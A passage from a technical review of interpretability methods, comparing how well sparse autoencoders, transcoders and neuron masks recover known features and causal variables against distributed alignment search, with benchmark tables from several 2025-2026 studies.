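Unlike language models, the toy networks in the parameter-decomposition experiments have known features. If a dictionary trained on GPT-2 has a latent for surnames, nobody can check whether GPT-2 itself has a surname feature in that direction, because nobody has a list of GPT-2's features. Reconstruction error, explanation scores and even RAVEL are substitutes for this check. To make the check possible, some researchers either generate artificial activations from a chosen list of feature directions or train a network whose own units can serve as the list.

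Tests with known features confirm that good reconstruction is a poor guide to whether an SAE has recovered them. In sanity checks on synthetic data, Korznikov and colleagues found that three of four SAE architectures recovered only 7 to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

### A language model with known units

The most realistic test so far comes from Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, who trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories. Its residual stream has 256 dimensions. Each MLP has 8,192 hidden neurons, but only the 8 with the largest activations stay on for each token:

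$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{out}\,\mathrm{TopK}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{in}\,x)\bigr).$$

Row $i$ of $V_{in}$ is the key of neuron $i$, the input pattern it responds to. Column $i$ of $V_{out}$ is the neuron's value $v_i$, the vector it adds to the residual stream when active. The MLP's output is therefore a sum of at most eight vectors from a fixed list of 8,192, which is the structure an SAE assumes.

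The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. Given a written explanation of a neuron, a language model was 86.6% accurate at telling which texts activate it, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary model with the same loss and 66.7% for an ordinary model with equally wide MLPs. Small groups of neurons were often enough to produce a prediction. On 15 of 16 prompts, the researchers could switch off all but 50 or fewer neurons and keep at least 95% of the predicted word's probability. The median number of neurons kept was 12.

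They then trained transcoders on the middle layer's MLP and SAEs on its output, each with 8,192 latents. To score a dictionary, they found the closest decoder direction $d_j$ to each true value vector and averaged the cosine similarities:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\,\cos(v_i,d_j).$$

A perfect dictionary scores 1. Random directions would score about 0.24, because one of the 8,192 candidates is usually fairly close by chance. The errors below are fractions of the output's variance, and all figures are averages over three random seeds.

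| Sparsity rule | Error: SAE | Error: transcoder | Value match: SAE | Value match: transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, $k=4$ | 0.068 | 0.024 | 0.378 | 0.661 |
| Top-k, $k=8$ | 0.036 | 0.009 | 0.464 | 0.709 |
| Top-k, $k=16$ | 0.025 | 0.007 | 0.469 | 0.720 |
| BatchTopK, $k=8$ | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.411 | 0.701 |
| Matryoshka, $k=8$ | 0.053 | 0.036 | 0.365 | 0.559 |

Transcoders did better than SAEs on every measure in every setting. With 8 active latents, their encoder directions also matched the true keys with an average similarity of 0.564. SAEs have no equivalent result because they don't take the MLP's input, but their encoder directions matched the true values with an average similarity of only 0.410.

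Even the transcoder's recovery is far from exact, since a cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees. The score also doesn't require a latent to be active on the same tokens as the neuron it matches, and several neurons can be matched to the same latent.

### Why the transcoder recovers more

The result is surprising because the SAE seems to have the easier job, since it receives its target as input. The network also meets the SAE's assumptions perfectly, because the SAE's decoder could be set to the true value vectors and the dictionary has exactly enough latents for them.

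Korznikov and colleagues attribute the result to the transcoder's stronger constraint. An SAE can reconstruct outputs using directions that are geometrically convenient but have no role in the computation. A transcoder has to reproduce the MLP's response to each input, which rules out many of these directions.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the SAE's reconstruction is also nearly four times worse. The true value vectors with the right activation values would give zero error, so the SAE isn't giving up faithfulness to gain accuracy. Its encoder may be part of the problem. Suppose the value vectors are random directions of length 1, with seven neurons active at a strength of 1 and an eighth at 0.5. An encoder that projects onto the true value vectors gives the eighth neuron a value of about 0.5. But the active vectors overlap slightly with all the others, and the largest value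 among the 8,184 inactive neurons is about 0.64, so the top-k rule usually keeps an inactive neuron's latent instead of the eighth's. The transcoder avoids this because it can apply the keys to the MLP's input, as the MLP does, and with 8 active latents it could copy the MLP exactly.

Korznikov and colleagues reply that transcoders with 4 or 16 active latents, or with a different sparsity rule, still do better even though they can no longer copy the MLP exactly. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, since they all still choose their latents by a linear readout of the same input. One could separate the two explanations by fixing an SAE's decoder to the true value vectors and training only its encoder. If the error stayed above 0.036, the encoder would be the obstacle, which would explain why training favors the wrong directions.

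Transcoders can also learn features that the network doesn't have. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, studied a network that computes absolute values with two units per coordinate:

$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

On random sparse inputs, a transcoder finds almost exactly these units. Olah then replaced 5% of the inputs with a single vector that has a 1 in each of the first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder developed a latent for that vector, which let it use one latent instead of three, although the network processes the vector like any other input. Such latents appear only when the data repeats and training also rewards sparsity. Adding a penalty for differences between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the network mostly fixed the problem, but left some of the other latents slightly rotated. Olah describes these results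 as very preliminary. They matter for language models because ordinary text contains many repeated passages.

### Sixteen thousand artificial features

Artificial activations allow larger tests than a trained network does. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate each activation vector as

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{16{,}384} c_i\,d_i + b,$$

where the $d_i$ are known directions in 768 dimensions, $b$ is a fixed offset, and most of the coefficients $c_i$ are zero. About 34 features are active at a time. The most common ones are present in up to 40% of samples and the rarest in 0.05%.

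The features also have some of the structure that makes real ones hard to separate. Most of them (10,880 of 16,384) belong to 128 trees, where a child can be active only if its parent is. If the parent is "animal", its children might be "dog" and "bird", and at most one can be active at a time. A child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's. Other correlations link features across the dataset.

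Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, and scored them in two ways. The first pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the absolute cosine similarities. The second, F1, tests whether a latent is active when its closest feature is present. It combines precision, the share of the latent's activations that are correct, with recall, the share of the feature's appearances that the latent catches. Matryoshka SAEs did best on both measures, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, even though they reconstructed the activations relatively poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs performed almost identically. Raising L0 increased recall but lowered precision.

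Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor feature recovery. They choose latents one at a time, subtracting each latent's contribution before choosing the next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. The SAEs were evidently using chance overlaps between features to improve reconstruction.

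No SAE came close to logistic regression, which was trained with labels on the same activations and reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Part of this lead may come from the scoring, because each classifier had a threshold tuned to maximise F1, while a latent counted as active whenever its value was above zero. The gap can't be due to features that aren't linear directions, because all the features in this test are linear directions.

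The narrow dictionary is a more serious complication. When an SAE has too few latents for all the features, minimizing squared error favors latents that mix several features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider a narrow dictionary realistic, since language models probably have more features than any dictionary has latents. But their results can't show how well the same SAEs would do with enough latents.

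Matryoshka SAEs may also have succeeded partly because of the trees, since the nested loss is designed to keep general features separate from specific ones. In the sparse transformer, where the dictionary had a latent for every neuron, Matryoshka training gave the lowest value match for both SAEs and transcoders. So a ranking of architectures on one set of known features may not hold on another.

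SynthSAEBench cannot test whether latents have the right effects, because no network uses its activations. Chanin (2026) uses SynthSAEBench to audit evaluation metrics in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, but has to leave out RAVEL for this reason.

### Matching directions without causal effects

A latent can point in a feature's direction without ever being active when that feature is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tests for this in a toy network that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and then reconstructs them. The network represents 22 of the features and drops the other 10. Bal trained two top-k SAEs with 128 latents each on the compressed activations. One has 4 active latents per input and works well. The other is deliberately degraded, with 13 active latents per input, which is more than the 8 dimensions of the activations.

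For each of the 22 features, Bal found the latent with the closest decoder direction, ignoring its sign, and counted the feature as recovered if the cosine was at least 0.90. To test the latent's causal effect, Bal presented the feature alone in 500 inputs, set the matched latent to zero, and ran the rest of the network. Bal called a latent causally inert if it was never active on those inputs, because setting it to zero could not change anything.

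The paper's main result is that up to 77% of recovered features in the degraded SAE were causally inert, compared with 9% in the good one. The 77% figure is misleading because it refers to 17 of all 22 matched features, and Bal identifies only one of those 17 as having passed the 0.90 bar. In a second run, with stricter control of numerical differences, 18 features passed in the degraded SAE and 3 of them (17%) were inert. That is one more than in the good SAE, which had 2 inert features out of 22 in both runs.

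Structural inertness, one of two causes Bal names, comes from how the network stores features. Two features that are rarely present together can share one axis, pointing in opposite directions. In the good SAE, one latent matched feature 1 and was always active when that feature was present. It was also the closest match for feature 8, with an absolute cosine of 0.9997, but pointed the opposite way. ReLU allows no negative activations, so the latent never responded to feature 8. Better training doesn't help, because it only aligns the latent more precisely with the shared axis.

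This is partly a flaw in the matching rule, since a signed cosine would not have counted feature 8 as recovered. The rule also keeps only the closest latent, so it would miss another that pointed in the right direction but matched slightly less closely. The sparse-transformer scores keep the sign, which avoids the problem.

Competitive inertness is a selection failure in which a latent points in roughly the right direction but other latents keep displacing it from the top $k$. Bal found this only in the degraded SAE and considers it the main reason for the 77% figure. Whether a feature counts as inert can depend on tiny numerical differences. One feature with a cosine of 0.924 counted as recovered but inert on Windows, but did not count as recovered on Linux.

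An inert latent can still be useful for steering. Setting the latent shared by features 1 and 8 to a negative value raised feature 8's output 310 times as much as it changed the other outputs on average. But the SAE never produces negative values, so an interchange intervention, which copies values from real inputs, could not have this effect.

Bal also tried the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts and directions estimated from example sentences. Only 7 concepts passed a much lower threshold of 0.5. One of them was inert, but 7 concepts are too few to estimate a rate.

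A latent that activates at the right time may still have no effect on the model's output. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* trained small transformers on artificial grammars whose rules are known, though the networks' internal features are not. One latent was active exactly when a sequence needed one more arithmetic expression to be complete. In four test sequences, setting this latent to zero or to either extreme did not change how many expressions the model wrote.

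### Objectives that still need this test

No published study appears to have tested end-to-end SAEs against known features. SynthSAEBench can't provide such a test because it has no later layers through which to compare outputs, but the sparse transformer could. Researchers could train Braun and colleagues' KL-only and downstream SAEs on the same MLP output and compare their decoder directions with the true value vectors. The KL-only SAE's latents change so much from one random seed to the next that this suggests it would do badly.

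No one appears to have run such a test on SAEs trained or selected by description length either. It would be easier to run, because description length depends only on the activations, which SynthSAEBench supplies. The closest results are from toy-network tests of parameter decomposition, in which Bushnaq and colleagues' method made fewer mistakes and needed less tuning than Braun and colleagues' earlier one. These results support looking for short descriptions of a network's mechanisms, but they don't show that description length would help an SAE.

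### Transfer to ordinary models

The failures probably generalize to ordinary language models better than the successes do. An SAE that can't recover linear features from data designed to fit its assumptions is unlikely to recover them in a model where those assumptions may not hold. A method that succeeds may do so partly because of how researchers built the test.

This concern applies especially to the sparse transformer, because its MLP has the same form as a top-k transcoder, while ordinary MLPs have no limit on active neurons. Many transcoder latents in Gemma 3 4B were close copies of individual neurons. If transcoders tend to copy neurons, that helps them in a model built so that its neurons are the correct features, but it could mislead researchers in other models. Transcoders may well keep their advantage over SAEs in ordinary models, but there is little reason to expect it to be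 as large.

Korznikov and colleagues have built most of what a better test would need. They trained an ordinary dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one with 8,192, leaving an error of 7.8% of the variance. The dense MLP mixes features much as ordinary models seem to. Each of its neurons draws 80% of its activity from about 150 of the original neurons, and one combines body parts, time expressions and two other unrelated patterns. The original neurons still provide a list of known features for a transcoder trained on the dense MLP to recover, and it could not do so by copying single neurons. They did not train any dictionaries on the dense MLP.

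Size is another limitation, since a small model of children's stories has few abstract features to find. Larger sparse models may be practical. Across 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues estimate that MLPs need to be only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss when the number of active neurons is cut from 64 to 8. But methods that succeed on small networks can work considerably less well on larger ones. In the language model that *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* decomposes, randomly weakening the supposedly unimportant parts leaves a model only as good as the original was after 27% of its training.

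## Direct comparisons with distributed alignment search

A DAS subspace is the nearest substitute for a list of known features in an ordinary language model, because an experiment has already shown that changing the subspace changes the answer in the intended way. If a dictionary has separate latents for the variable that DAS found, a mask over its latents should score about as well as DAS on the same pairs of inputs. Chaudhary and Geiger made this comparison on GPT-2 small, using dictionaries that included the two kinds of end-to-end SAE. Mueller and colleagues later made a broader comparison on larger models, using only SAEs trained for reconstruction.

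### Four SAEs and forty cities

Chaudhary and Geiger tried to change the country that GPT-2 small assigns to a city without changing the continent, and to change the continent without changing the country. The model is weak at geography, so each prompt begins with five solved examples, such as "Toronto is a city in the country of Canada". They kept only single-token cities whose country and continent the model identified correctly, which left 40. Pairing every city with every city gives 1,600 swaps for each of the two tasks. They trained on 70% of these, used 10% for validation and tested on the remaining 320. They intervened only on the residual stream at the city's token.

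The four dictionaries were two local SAEs (a top-k SAE from OpenAI and a standard ReLU SAE by Joseph Bloom) and Braun and colleagues' KL-only and downstream SAEs. The KL-only SAE was trained to preserve the model's output, and the downstream SAE was trained to preserve later activations as well. Layers 1 and 5 here are layers 2 and 6 in Braun and colleagues' paper, because Chaudhary and Geiger number layers by the block before the activation rather than the block after it.

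The table gives results for changing the country, in percent. The gap closed is 0 for a mask over neurons and 100 for DAS.

| Features | Layer 1: country changed | Layer 1: continent kept | Layer 1: disentangle score | Layer 1: gap closed | Layer 5: disentangle score | Layer 5: gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 | 0 | 73 | 0 |
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
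| Top-k SAE | 95 | 51 | 73 | 9 | 70 | −14 |
| Standard local SAE | 49 | 36 | 43 | −122 | 64 | −43 |
| KL-only SAE | 84 | 24 | 54 | −74 | 44 | −138 |
| Downstream SAE | 86 | 33 | 59 | −52 | 44 | −138 |

No SAE comes close to DAS. The top-k SAE beats neurons by two points at layer 1, but with 320 test swaps a difference that small could easily be chance. At layer 5, all four SAEs do worse than neurons. The end-to-end SAEs do better than the standard local SAE at layer 1 but much worse at layer 5.

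Changing the continent instead gives almost the same results. At layer 1, neurons score 72, DAS 96, the top-k SAE 73, the standard SAE 45, the KL-only SAE 52 and the downstream SAE 57. DAS stays at about 95 for the first seven layers and then declines, because by then the model has begun to move information about the city to other tokens.

### A baseline that barely separates the attributes

A score of 71 for neurons may involve almost no separation of country from continent. A mask that swaps the whole vector changes the country every time, and it still gets the continent right whenever the two cities are on the same one. If 46% of the pairs share a continent, this mask scores 100 on country and 46 on continent, an average of 73.

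The neuron mask for changing the country swaps 89% of the coordinates. It changes the country in 96% of cases and keeps the continent in 46%. The mask for changing the continent swaps only 12% of the coordinates. It keeps the country in 97% of cases and changes the continent in 48%, but swapping nothing would give about the same result if nearly half the pairs share a continent. Both neuron scores are therefore consistent with the first mask having learned to swap nearly everything and the second nearly nothing.

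If so, the top-k SAE isolates the country only slightly, and the other SAEs do worse than an intervention that needs no features. The country subspace found by DAS is also large, with 76% of the rotated dimensions, but intervening on it keeps the continent in 93% of cases. A linear map can separate country from continent at this site, but neither neurons nor any of the SAEs provide the right directions.

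The DAS score may be somewhat inflated. A rotation of 768 dimensions has about 295,000 free parameters, while a mask over neurons has 768, and both train on 1,120 swaps. The test pairs are new, but they involve the same 40 cities as the training pairs. Chaudhary and Geiger chose this split to give the SAEs the best chance, but it probably helps DAS at least as much, since a flexible rotation can adapt to particular cities. A test on unseen cities would show how much of DAS's score of 94 depends on this overlap.

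### Problems with the end-to-end result

This seems to be the only published comparison of end-to-end SAEs with DAS, so its weaknesses matter. One is that the SAEs differ in more than their objective. The fairest way to isolate the objective is to compare the end-to-end SAEs with the standard local one, because all three use ReLU and an L1 penalty. But the local SAE comes from a different group with a different training set-up, and one of Braun and colleagues' own local SAEs would have been a much better control. The two local SAEs in the table score 73 and 43 at layer 1, so differences unrelated to end-to-end training can easily be larger than its effect.

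Reconstruction error is another problem. At layer 1, the squared error is 152 for the top-k SAE, 551 for the standard SAE and more than 2,100 for both end-to-end SAEs. This is expected because the end-to-end losses have no error term at the SAE's own layer. End-to-end SAEs are trained to produce reconstructions that later layers can use, but only from the latents of a single real activation. A swap decodes a mixture of latents from two activations, and nothing in training ensures that later layers can use the result. Chaudhary and Geiger do not describe adding the reconstruction error back.

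They did measure how often the model still names the right country when it runs on a plain reconstruction, with no swap, which allows a rough consistency check. If a mask swapped every latent, the city's vector would become the reconstruction of the other city's vector, and the model should name the other city's country about as often as it names the right country with plain reconstructions. The actual masks swap roughly two-thirds of the active latents, so the two rates should be fairly close.

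| SAE | Layer 1: plain reconstruction | Layer 1: after the swap | Layer 5: plain reconstruction | Layer 5: after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 95 | 95 | 88 | 88 |
| Standard local | 56 | 49 | 77 | 79 |
| KL-only | 67 | 84 | 84 | 66 |
| Downstream | 1 | 86 | 83 | 66 |

They are close for the two local SAEs and far apart for both end-to-end SAEs. The downstream SAE at layer 1 is the oddest case. With its plain reconstructions, the model names the right country for about 1 prompt in 112, yet after a swap it names the intended country 86% of the time, and it is hard to see how both can be true.

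At layer 5 the discrepancy runs the other way. Swapping all of the KL-only SAE's latents should change the country in about 84% of cases. The model gets 76% of continents right with this SAE's reconstructions, so if 46% of pairs share a continent, the same swap should leave about 35% of continents correct. That would make a disentangle score of about 60, but the trained mask reached only 44. Either the mask training failed for these SAEs or the reconstruction and intervention tests handled them differently. (The paper also seems to have exchanged the labels of the two end-to-end SAEs at layer 5, judging by its appendix, though this hardly matters when both score 44.)

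In "Paris is in the country of", the city comes before the question, so its activation cannot depend on which attribute the prompt asks about unless earlier text indicates the attribute. The five solved examples at the start of each prompt do indicate it. The same city may therefore have different activations in country prompts and continent prompts, and an intervention could look selective partly for that reason. Such lists of examples are also unlike most of the ordinary text on which researchers train SAEs.

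Chaudhary and Geiger find no evidence that end-to-end training helped separate the two attributes, but weak evidence that it helped preserve the model's knowledge, because at layer 5 the end-to-end SAEs had by far the largest errors yet did comparatively little damage. This seems right. The experiment gives no reason to think that end-to-end training narrows the gap with DAS, but it is too confounded to show that such training widens the gap.

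### The causal-variable track of MIB

Mueller and colleagues tested DAS, neurons and SAEs on several tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The SAEs come from GemmaScope and LlamaScope, two public collections trained for reconstruction, so the results don't directly test other training objectives. They provide a better estimate of how much another objective would have to improve SAEs for them to match DAS.

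The tasks include RAVEL, with a city's continent, country and language as the variables. Half of the test prompts ask about the attribute that the intervention targets and half ask about another, so interchange accuracy, like the disentangle score, measures both whether the intervention changes the targeted attribute and whether it leaves the others unchanged. The source inputs are harder than Chaudhary and Geiger's. Half are questions about a different attribute, and half are Wikipedia sentences that mention the city.

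In the multiple-choice tasks, the variable of interest is the position of the right answer among four options. Suppose the right answer is the third option in the source and the first in the base. If the intervention transfers only the position, the model should give the letter of the base's third option. If it transfers the answer, the model gives the letter of the source's right answer. One set of questions is about the colours of objects, and another, ARC (Easy), is about school science.

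Mueller and colleagues tried a few token positions at each layer and kept the best. The table shows the average over layers in percent, with the best layer's result in brackets. "Full vector" means swapping the whole activation.

| Variable | Model | DAS | Neuron mask | SAE mask | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | Gemma-2 | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Continent | Llama-3.1 | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
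| Country | Gemma-2 | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| Country | Llama-3.1 | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Language | Gemma-2 | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |
| Language | Llama-3.1 | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |
| Answer position, colours | Gemma-2 | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Answer position, colours | Llama-3.1 | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
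| Answer position, science | Gemma-2 | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| Answer position, science | Llama-3.1 | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Carry | Gemma-2 | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| Carry | Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

The SAE mask has a lower average than the neuron mask in all 12 rows, though some of the differences are tiny. For scale, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports an average RAVEL score of 0.717 for one set of SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with a standard deviation of 0.009 across five training seeds. A one-point difference between neurons and SAEs on Gemma's language variable is therefore unimportant, but the 8- to 14-point differences on answer position do matter.

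On Gemma-2, SAEs close an average of −22% of the gap between neurons and DAS for continent, −13% for language and −100% for country. The country figure is so large only because it divides a four-point shortfall by a four-point gap. At the best layer, SAEs do slightly better than neurons on continent and language, closing 7 to 8% of the gap, but DAS still leads them by 13 points on continent and 11 on language.

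Here the neuron baseline does seem to isolate something, since it reaches 71 at its best layer on Gemma's continent variable, compared with 62 for swapping the full vector. On RAVEL, SAE masks average 1 to 3 points higher than masks over principal components for every attribute in both models, so Mueller and colleagues are too harsh in describing SAE masks as the worst method except for swapping the full vector.

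### Reconstruction error in the larger test

Unlike Chaudhary and Geiger, Mueller and colleagues add the reconstruction error back. If $h_b$ is the base activation, $f_b$ its latents, $f$ the latents after the swap and $D$ the decoder, the model continues from

$$h' = D(f) + \bigl(h_b - D(f_b)\bigr).$$

When no latents are swapped, $f$ equals $f_b$ and the model receives exactly $h_b$. Inserting the SAE therefore can't degrade the model's performance by itself, and something else must explain the shortfall in the table.

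The correction also limits what a mask can change, because the bracketed term always comes from the base. If the SAE's errors contain some information about the answer, even a mask that swaps every latent leaves the base's version of that information in place. The answer-position results suggest this may matter. In all four of those rows, swapping the full vector at the best layer does better than the best SAE mask (77 against 65 on Gemma's colour questions). If the errors were unimportant, a mask that selected every latent would come close to swapping the full vector.

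The mask may also have trained badly, since it must select from thousands of latents and the colour task has only 110 training questions. But SAEs also fall short of the full vector on the science task, which has 2,251 training questions. Either way, the SAE scores are not a firm upper limit on what the latents could do.

### Variables that nobody has located

The whole comparison fails in the carry results. All the methods are at chance on Gemma-2, which tokenizes multi-digit numbers one digit at a time. On Llama-3.1, DAS reaches 65% at its best layer, but how it reaches that score makes even this modest success doubtful.

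Some test pairs change the carry but keep the tens digits of the two numbers fixed. For example, with 17 + 25 = 42 as the base and 11 + 21 = 32 as the source, setting the carry to 0 should produce 32. Copying the tens digit of the source's answer also produces 32, without any carry variable. A random source such as 30 + 47 = 77 separates the two explanations, because removing the carry should still give 32, while copying the tens digit gives 72. DAS fails completely on random pairs like this. Mueller and colleagues conclude that DAS had probably found the tens digit of the answer, and that the models may have no carry variable or may represent it non-linearly.

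DAS is a limited benchmark for SAEs. A poor SAE score isn't evidence of a bad dictionary if DAS also fails, because there may be no linear variable to find. Even when DAS succeeds, the test pairs limit how well its subspace is identified.

The benchmark also includes the name-tracking task on GPT-2 small, but does not test SAEs on it. The variables are the subject's position and identity, which four attention heads carry, and the metric is squared error. DAS barely improves on neurons for position (2.20 against 2.22) but improves more for identity (2.08 against 2.35). The advantage of learning new directions seems to depend a good deal on the variable.

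### A higher supervised ceiling

DAS itself leaves room for improvement. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report the results of an open competition on MIB. One team, Hirlimann and colleagues, entered two extensions of DAS in the causal-variable track. The more complex one adds a small neural network while DAS is training:

$$u = \mathrm{GeLU}(W_u x), \qquad \hat{x} = \tanh(W_d\,u),$$

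where GeLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The simpler one leaves out the network and uses only the tanh. Both did much better than DAS on RAVEL with Llama-3.1.

| Variable | DAS | Tanh only | Small network | SAE mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) | 64 (72) |
| Country | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) | 50 (57) |
| Language | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) | 55 (57) |

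On country, the distance between SAEs and the best supervised method grows from 8 points to 20. The fraction of the gap closed moves towards zero, from −60% to −18%, even though SAEs fall further behind, because the same three-point shortfall against neurons is divided by a larger gap. The distance in points is therefore more informative for a method that does worse than the baseline.

The extensions helped little or not at all elsewhere. The small network raised Llama's average on answer position in the colour task from 77 to 81. The simpler version scored 53 on the carry, compared with 54 for DAS, so a modest non-linearity did not find a carry variable that DAS had missed.

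Arad and colleagues warn that a highly expressive featurizer (a learned map from activations to features) can find features that the model doesn't have, because the featurizer may compute the variable itself. They want further checks before the new scores are treated as evidence about the model. This worry is somewhat less pressing on RAVEL, where the simpler version does as well as the more complex one. They also note that the small network is used only during training. If nothing non-linear remains at test time, the better subspaces are linear ones that ordinary DAS could have found but didn't, so its performance was never an upper bound for linear methods.

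### Recent evidence about neurons

Masks over neurons are a surprisingly hard baseline to beat. One possible reason, suggested by research from late 2026, is that individual neurons are much easier to interpret than most researchers had assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis, and says the numbers depend on what counts as a single job.

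The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has more systematic tests. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of a 35-billion-parameter model raised its loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages that activate that neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs alone suggest two unrelated functions, but it adds the token "John" in both cases. Across their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

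They also find that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact. A variable such as a city's country may therefore be spread over many readable neurons. If so, a method that can combine neurons into one direction has an advantage over a mask, which can only include or exclude each one.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) disputes the broader claim. It measures how many neurons 23 models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. The share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises about twentyfold. Explaining what a large model does on a single token could still involve a great many neurons, even if each one is clear.

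These findings explain the DAS comparisons only loosely, because "neuron" means different things in the two literatures. Cammarata and the others study the hidden units of MLPs, while the neurons in Mueller and colleagues' table are coordinates of the residual stream. An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to that stream, and the vector is normally spread over many coordinates, so the neuron can have a clear meaning without any one coordinate having one.

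A less interesting explanation for the strong baseline is that a supervised mask can do fairly well with almost any large set of directions, as it did with the nearly random SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. One could test this by randomly rotating the residual stream before training the mask. If the score hardly changed, the baseline's performance would not depend on the original coordinates.

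The new work suggests a stronger baseline for transcoders: the MLP's own neurons, which transcoder latents often resemble. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) finds that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do, although they are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labels. If a transcoder does no better than the MLP it imitates, there is little reason to train one for this purpose.

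### Objectives with no comparison

Apart from end-to-end training, most unsupervised alternatives to plain reconstruction seem to have no published comparison with DAS. None has turned up for SAEs with a short KL fine-tune, gradient SAEs, transcoders of any type, SAEs chosen by description length, or parameter decomposition. Matryoshka SAEs can be compared with DAS because SAEBench scores them on the same version of RAVEL as its DAS reference.

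Work from 2026 mostly makes other comparisons. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* compares KL-trained transcoders with a decomposition of the model's weights, and Korznikov and colleagues score transcoders against a network's known neurons. Papers that use RAVEL tend to compare one dictionary with another. For example, *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty against feature splitting and absorption to BatchTopK SAEs and finds that it leaves their RAVEL scores about the same.

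KL fine-tuning is probably the easiest case to test, because researchers can compare the same SAE before and after fine-tuning. The architecture, dictionary size and most of the training would be identical, which would remove the main confound in Chaudhary and Geiger's experiment. For SAEs trained end to end from the start, the equivalent control is Braun and colleagues' local SAEs.

Such a test would have to report scores both with and without the reconstruction error added back, because this choice could decide the result for end-to-end SAEs, whose reconstructions are much shorter than the original activations. Suppose the activation for Paris contains "France" at a strength of 3 and the SAE's reconstruction contains it at a strength of 1. Swapping in Tokyo's latents gives "Japan" at a strength of 1 and no "France", which may be enough for the model to answer "Japan", since later blocks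 normalise the vector before reading it. Adding the base's error back restores "France" at a strength of 2, and the model will probably still answer "France". Adding the error back protects a local SAE from unfair damage, but it could hide a good country latent in an end-to-end one.

Repeating Chaudhary and Geiger's masking experiments with a proper control would take little computation. They report that the originals took about 36 hours on a single 24 GB graphics card, and the SAEs needed already exist.

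## Disentanglement and steering scores by training objective

Few training objectives have a published comparison with DAS, but several have scores on benchmarks that rank dictionaries against one another. The main benchmark, SAEBench, includes tests of how well latents separate related concepts. AxBench tests steering, or pushing a model's output towards a chosen concept.

### SAEBench's interventions

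For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs on activations from middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. The SAEs cover seven types, three dictionary sizes (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six levels of sparsity. Four of the benchmark's eight metrics change latents and measure the effect.

One test is RAVEL, used here with three attributes each for cities and Nobel laureates. Another test, unlearning, selects latents that are active on biology text but rarely on ordinary text, sets them to negative values whenever they activate, and measures how far the model's accuracy on questions about dangerous biology falls. Settings count only if they keep accuracy on unrelated questions above 99%.

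Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased classifier. The classifier learns to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female, so it picks up gender as well as profession. The test then sets the latents that contribute most to gender to zero and measures the classifier's accuracy on a balanced set of biographies:

$$\frac{A_{abl}-A_{base}}{A_{oracle}-A_{base}} .$$

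Here $A_{base}$ is the accuracy before the change, $A_{abl}$ the accuracy after it, and $A_{oracle}$ the accuracy of a classifier trained on profession alone. If accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.74 and the oracle reaches 0.95, the score is 0.4.

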